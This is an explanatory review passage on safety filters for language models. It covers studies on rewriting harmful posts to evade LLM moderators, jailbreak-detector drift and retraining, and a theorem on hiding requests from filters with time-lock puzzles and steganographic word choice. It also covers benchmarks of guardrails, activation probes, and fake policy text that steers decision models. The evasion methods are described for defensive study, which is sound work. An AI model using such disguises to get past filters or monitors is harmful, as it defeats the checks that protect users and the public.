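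A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and another model classified its harmful meaning as still recognizable. People checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation and recognized the harm in 228 of the 272 that the model had labeled recognizable, and in 128 of the 166 that it had rejected. The automatic measure therefore missed 128 successful evasions and wrongly counted 44.

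Seven large LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as moderators. On average they missed 38.4% of the original posts and 80.3% of the rewritten ones. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Abuse, the category closest to hate speech, was the hardest to disguise from these models. Rewrites of abuse succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, compared with 91.7% for pornography. Against models with only a few billion parameters, rewrites of abuse succeeded 95.3% of the time.

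Training on ordinary moderation data hardly helped. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 5,000 labeled posts from a real platform. The success rate fell by 3.1 points for one model and rose by 0.2 and 1.9 points for the other two.

An attacker can also practice on one moderator and then target another. When the researchers submitted rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini to one of the other two, 49% to 55% succeeded without further changes. Attacks on chatbots may transfer less well. In the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, only 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen also worked in a single attempt on Llama with the same defense.

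The EvoHarmBench results depend heavily on which model rewrites the posts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rewriting model used in the main tests succeeded 73.0% of the time, but GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12.3% of the time, mostly because it refused or wrote something harmless. The starting miss rate of 38.4% is also higher than it would be for typical harmful posts, because every post in the collection had already escaped moderation once.

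The study did not test any non-LLM classifiers, so it can't show whether a fine-tuned encoder would do better or worse than an LLM. It also did not measure false positives, so a moderator that still caught rewritten posts may have done so simply by flagging more posts.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

Small classifiers have an advantage against attackers who adapt because developers can retrain them quickly and with little compute. Regular retraining works well when attacks change slowly. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023, ordered by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.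 Retraining on correct labels instead worked no better.

The detector in that study was a three-billion-parameter LLM fine-tuned as a classifier, but the bigger limitation is the choice of attackers. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks also combine one of 76 templates from a single website with different harmful requests, so the same wording returned week after week. The study is therefore good evidence about people who copy popular jailbreaks, but weak evidence about those who invent new ones.

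Training a detector on its own verdicts could weaken it against a skilled attacker. If the detector gives a new attack a low score, the next round of training will include that attack as a harmless example. Excluding uncertain verdicts wouldn't prevent this, since the attacks that detectors missed in Biswas's tests usually had scores very close to zero.

Piet and colleagues therefore propose a second check that doesn't depend on what an attack looks like, but can only find an attack after it has worked. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system removes the harmful request from the prompt, inserts ten other requests that the model normally refuses, and tests whether the model now answers them. This check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, making it less accurate than the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed.

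A more ambitious approach is to train the attacker and the guard against each other. *DARWIN* (2026) found that this made the guard more robust than training it on a fixed set of attacks. Later guards also resisted earlier attackers better than earlier guards did. But newer attackers still beat older guards, succeeding 84% of the time in one pairing, and guards still had weaknesses against kinds of attack left out of training.

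*FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail. The guardrail improved mainly in the early rounds. After that, the average attack success rate stayed between about 33% and 38%, far lower than with no guardrail. Each new attacker did slightly better against the current guardrail than the previous attacker had.

Large language models trained on limited collections of attacks also tend to learn only those attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI addressed this by training an attacking model together with a varied group of defending models. The method made OpenAI's models more robust, but the researchers still call robustness "far from solved".

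Retraining a detector on new attacks without similar harmless texts can also teach it to flag a whole style of writing, including harmless text, as happened with the encoder that learned to treat all encoded text as an attack. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a retraining loop with a safeguard against this. Automated attackers continually test the live classifier, and the developers add its errors to the training data, both the attacks it misses and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocks. They deploy a new version only if recall holds up and false positives stay within a set limit. Someone still has to work out which of the many machine-generated failures are real.

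Retraining helps more when it is fast relative to the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs two days to find a new evasion, and the service needs seven days to notice it, label examples and deploy a new classifier. The attacker then has a working evasion for seven days out of every nine. If the service needs only one day, that falls to one day in three. Training a linear model may take minutes, so most of the delay is likely to come from noticing the attack, because a missed attack triggers no alert.

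Shortening that period is useful for a platform that wants fewer hateful posts, since every post it catches reduces the harm. It is much less useful for a chatbot that must never reveal a particular piece of dangerous information, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

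## Whether a small classifier can screen a stronger model

Retraining a filter on the attacks it missed may not help if the filter is too weak to interpret the next attack. Most filters are much smaller than the model they protect, so an attacker may be able to write prompts that only the model can interpret.

### The capability-gap argument

One argument against using a small classifier to screen a stronger model is that the model can interpret text the classifier can't. A large language model can follow base64, rare languages, long stories and requests spread over several messages, while a filter with a thousandth of its parameters can follow few of these. Developers can close particular gaps, for example by decoding base64 before the text reaches the filter, but they have to know about each gap first.

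The next premise is that the filter uses less computation than the model. A filter runs on every message, so operators want it to be fast and cheap to run, while the model may work on a single answer for minutes. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes this as a difference in the depth of reasoning. But operators choose how much computation the filter gets, and they can give it more.

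These premises don't prove that an attacker can make a harmful request look harmless to the filter, because many disguises leave a sign that a test can detect with little compute. For example, a filter can flag base64 as unusual text without knowing how to decode it.

To look for a limit experimentally, Dutt and colleagues put filters around a range of LLMs and let each filter examine more and more candidate answers. The rate of harmful answers fell at first, then leveled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence about trained classifiers, because most of the filters scored answers by keywords, and a keyword rule was also used to label answers as harmful. Some of the remaining answers labeled harmful may be harmless text that contains a listed word.

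### The theorem of Ball and colleagues

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, an attacker can disguise harmful prompts so that no filter faster than the model can detect them. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can solve quickly but which takes anyone else a set amount of computing time.

The best-known version multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and asks for

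r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Someone who knows only n has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and cryptographers assume that using more computers doesn't help. The maker, who knows the primes, can shrink the exponent first. Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The slow method needs ten squarings. The maker divides the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and finds the answer at once: 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is far too large for anyone to factor.

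The proof has four steps:

1. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. The attacker uses these bits to make the random choices in writing an ordinary prompt. If a program that writes cooking questions would pick soup, bread, rice or salad with equal probability, two bits determine the choice.
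3. The model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. A filter that is much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time. Without the solution, it can't tell the bits from random ones, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent question about soup.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. A quantum computer could break the puzzles based on squaring, but newer ones are based on a problem that may be hard even for quantum computers. The theorem also requires that innocent prompts vary enough to carry the hidden bits, and that the filter lets most innocent prompts through.

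Two further theorems rule out any filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any filter that could run in practice), even one with more computing power than the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. Both rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions than the main theorem but require a model that cooperates with attackers.

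Letting a filter rewrite prompts doesn't necessarily help either. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive the filter's edits, a hidden request can too.

Output filters have more information because they see both the prompt and the answer. But Ball and colleagues prove that for any LLM there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that an imaginary oracle decides what is harmful and that neither the model nor the filter can consult it. The result is therefore about answers whose harm is hard to recognize, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. In their own construction for prompts, the model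 answers the hidden request in the normal way, so an output filter could still catch a plainly harmful answer unless the request also asked the model to disguise it.

### Does the theorem apply to real filters?

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that there are models no fast filter can protect, but not that any current chatbot is one of them. The model in the proof has a built-in decoding procedure, and it is unclear why ordinary training would teach an LLM that procedure. An attacker could describe the procedure in the prompt, but the filter's input would then include the description.

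Ball and colleagues grant that their model may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. That is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show how likely such an attack on a chatbot is. The theorem matters most to operators running a model they didn't train and don't trust, because someone else could have built in a hidden procedure.

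Another reply is that a service can refuse input it can't read. This blocks many ciphers, which current models can often decode, but not the prompts in the proof, which look like ordinary questions. It also doesn't block requests disguised as stories or research, which are readable and need no special model. Such requests are probably a bigger practical problem for small filters than time-lock puzzles.

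Operators can also give the filter more computation. The main theorem covers only filters much faster than the model, and a slower filter could solve the puzzle. But it would have to run that long on every prompt, because it can't tell which ones contain a puzzle. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would keep an untrusted model if they had a trusted filter of similar power. One answer is that screening is often easier than the task. For example, recognizing a request for a forged passport takes less skill than forging one. The theorem proves that screening isn't always easier, but it may be for most of the requests a chatbot receives.

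### BELLS

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) measures how far real filters fall short using BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety center CeSIA. BELLS varies how harmful a request is (harmless, borderline or harmful) and whether it is direct or inside a jailbreak. It has 990 direct prompts, which cover 11 kinds of harm, and over 5,000 jailbreak versions made with codes, fictional stories or an automated attacker.

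In January and February 2025, the researchers tested five products sold or released as safety filters. They also asked six general LLMs to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The table shows some of the results. (The paper's summary seems to have the headings of its two detection columns reversed. The order here follows its separate results for direct requests.)

| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Harmless direct requests flagged |
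|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught none of the direct requests in nine of the 11 categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. It did well on some elaborate jailbreaks, but its detection rate fell to 0% on simple codes like base64. All six general LLMs scored higher overall than any of the products. NeMo, the best of the products, is itself an LLM filter that runs GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt.

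Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that misuse detection depends on general ability. They call this a "bitter lesson", after the idea in AI research that general methods that use more computation tend to beat specialized ones.

The main objection is that some of these products were doing a job they weren't built for. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to manipulate a model, so by Meta's definition it is correct to ignore a plain harmful request. The researchers' blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, replies that a real filter has to handle many kinds of threat. That is a fair criticism of relying on Prompt Guard alone, but it doesn't show that small classifiers can't detect harmful requests, because Prompt Guard wasn't trained to detect them. The failures on base64 are better evidence for the capability gap, although decoding the text first would fix many of them.

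BELLS also found that LLMs often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts and Mistral Large on more than 50%, counting both these cases and refusals of requests that the model had classified as benign. A separate check can therefore add protection even if the same model does the checking.

### Newer comparisons

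*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. It deals with much of the objection by testing most specialized systems only on their main task. General LLMs did not lead on every task.

| Task | System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | LLM trained as a filter | 94.9% | 0.0% |
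| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General LLM | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialized detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | General LLM | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Fine-tuned encoder | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | Specialized detector | 95.6% | 14.4% |

On harmful requests, the difference between the two systems in the table is not statistically significant, and Qwen3Guard took about a quarter of the time. But Qwen3Guard is an LLM with eight billion parameters, so its success is little evidence of how well non-LLM classifiers would do.

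General LLMs clearly outperformed dedicated detectors on jailbreaks. Every dedicated detector flagged more than 25% of the harmless prompts on average. Differing definitions explain part of this high rate, because Waibl and colleagues labeled a harmless question inside a jailbreak template as harmless, while Meta's detector is supposed to flag it. One commenter on the BELLS blog post saw no problem with blocking such prompts, since ordinary users don't write jailbreaks. The researchers replied that novelists and others may have good reasons to write convoluted prompts.

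Prompt injection is the only task where a non-LLM classifier clearly beat the general LLMs. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks, compared with 69.2% for the best general LLM. However, the general LLMs were at a disadvantage because they were instructed to look for harm instead of injections. The two test collections were also public, so some detectors may have trained on them. PIGuard's results also depend heavily on the data, and its detection rate on AgentDojo was very low.

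More capable LLMs were not always better at catching attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught almost the same share of attacks as Sonnet 4.5, although it flagged fewer harmless prompts (14.4%, compared with 25.6%). Nearly every system failed on text drawn as a picture. General LLMs caught a median of 10.1% of these attacks, and the two detectors that caught most of them also flagged most of the harmless drawings.

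### Cost, speed and instructions

The simplest argument for a small classifier is that it is cheaper and faster to run. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard cost about two cents per thousand prompts, while GPT-5.2 cost 95 cents per thousand when it screened answers. On jailbreak detection, the median general LLM took 37 times as long as the median specialized system. Linear models are faster still. Mirror's takes a fraction of a millisecond, although its strong accuracy result comes from its developer's own test.

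Some of the delay need not affect users. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, points out that an input filter can often run alongside the main model. An output filter may have to hold back text until it has checked it. Both kinds of filter still require extra computing. A commenter on the BELLS post noted that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computing a service needs. The researchers suggested using a smaller model from the same family, which they guessed would add about 10%, but they had not tested this.

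A non-LLM classifier also doesn't follow instructions, whereas the phishing study described earlier found that instructions hidden in a text can sway an LLM judge. Artificial Analysis told one group of models never to follow instructions inside a user's message, but this works only if the model gives that instruction priority over the ones in the message.

The style of a text can influence a judge too. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After a different model paraphrased the Mistral-written prompts, the rate fell to 94%, while the scores of other systems barely changed. Waibl and colleagues suspect that the judge was responding to patterns in a related model's writing.

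### Activation probes

A probe avoids part of the capability gap because it reads the protected model's internal activations. If the model has decoded a message, the decoded content may appear in those activations, even though a separate text filter would receive only the encoded text. The main theorem also does not apply to probes, since it covers filters without access to the model's internals.

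Anthropic's 2025 study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested probes as a cheaper way to detect requests about biological weapons. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. A linear probe adds almost nothing because it reuses representations the model has already computed.

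The best low-cost version gives each token a score s_t between 0 and 1, then updates a moving average:

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_(t−1)

The moving average starts at 0, and the final score is the highest value it reaches. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, ten tokens in a row score 0.9 and the rest score 0. The moving average rises to almost 0.9, while the plain average is only 0.009. This lets the probe detect a short dangerous passage in a long prompt.

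The researchers trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, then tested them on new disguises and on attacks that people had written against other classifiers. They compared results at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The moving-average probe did better than a separate classifier that cost 2% as much as the main model, but not as well as one that cost 9%. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier worked better. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier with a 25% overhead, at an estimated cost of about 4%. (Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential, so the costs of its own methods are illustrative.)

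Probes also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and sends 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier the size of the main model, the average compute per harmless prompt is 5.1% of the main model's. In the study, such cascades used less than a tenth of the compute of the full-size classifier, with little loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the two stages raised false alarms on different prompts.

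None of these results come from attackers trying to beat the probes, because the people who wrote the test attacks didn't know about the probes or have access to them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be more vulnerable to a direct attack than separate classifiers, partly because they are built into the model under attack. In a cascade, an attacker may need to fool only the probe. The attacks that text encoders missed in *Confidently Wrong* usually scored too close to zero to count as doubtful.

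Probes, which read the model's internal activity, aren't guaranteed to work well on new data either. In Fomin's tests, Prompt Guard 2 outperformed a probe on unfamiliar datasets at the same false positive rate. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which businesses that use a model through an online service usually don't have.

### Small LLM judges

Another compromise is to use a small, cheap LLM as the judge. Le and colleagues at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built one for public service chatbots. It sets aside any fictional or academic framing, identifies the underlying request and drafts a verdict. It must then criticize the draft before giving a final verdict and confidence level. It can also read the whole conversation, which helps with requests spread over several messages.

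Le and colleagues tested it on 770 harmless prompts, selected by hand from real traffic, and 159 attacks. The recall figures below are from their paper, and the false positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall it reports.

| Detector | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Encoder | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 s |
| ProtectAI | Encoder | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 s |
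| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | LLM trained as a filter | 54.1% | 9.6% | 1.00 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | LLM trained as a filter | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | LLM judge | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.52 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LLM judge | 91.8% | 4.8% | 2.02 s |

Prompt Guard and Gemini 3 Flash each raised 37 false alarms, but Prompt Guard caught 25 attacks and Gemini caught 146. A badly chosen threshold can't explain this gap, because the two had the same false positive rate. The gap may partly reflect Gemini's broader definition of an attack, since its instructions cover requests for detailed harmful methods as well as attempts to bypass rules. GPT-4o generated the attacks and decided which had worked, so the test set may not represent attacks by people.

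The judge still raises too many false alarms to block users automatically if attacks are rare. GovTech uses the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite version in its live service. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 2% of that version's alarms would be correct, assuming the same false positive rate as in the test. The rate may be lower on ordinary traffic, because some of the harmless test prompts were chosen for their resemblance to attacks. Combining several judges brought only small gains, and adding more models often made the results worse.

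### Decision models

Since the autumn of 2026, several companies have offered "decision models" as cheaper alternatives to LLM judges. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) describes how such a model takes a situation and a set of options and returns one option, or a probability for each, instead of text. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists products from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. TypeSafe's Jev is one of the two models that Mazzoni and Failla tested on content moderation.

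These models now compete with conventional filters. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, October 2026) compared Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. As with any classifier, operators still have to choose a threshold, and Husain and Saha warn that people use the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

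Decision models return a choice or a score, as non-LLM classifiers do, but they can also take written rules, so an operator can change a policy without retraining. Attackers can exploit this by supplying rules of their own. *Jev as a judge* (Frichette and Al-Kassar, 2026) showed that fake policy text could steer Jev's decisions and get past a check on risky actions by AI agents. Restricting a model's output to a choice or a score doesn't stop it from following instructions in the text it is judging.
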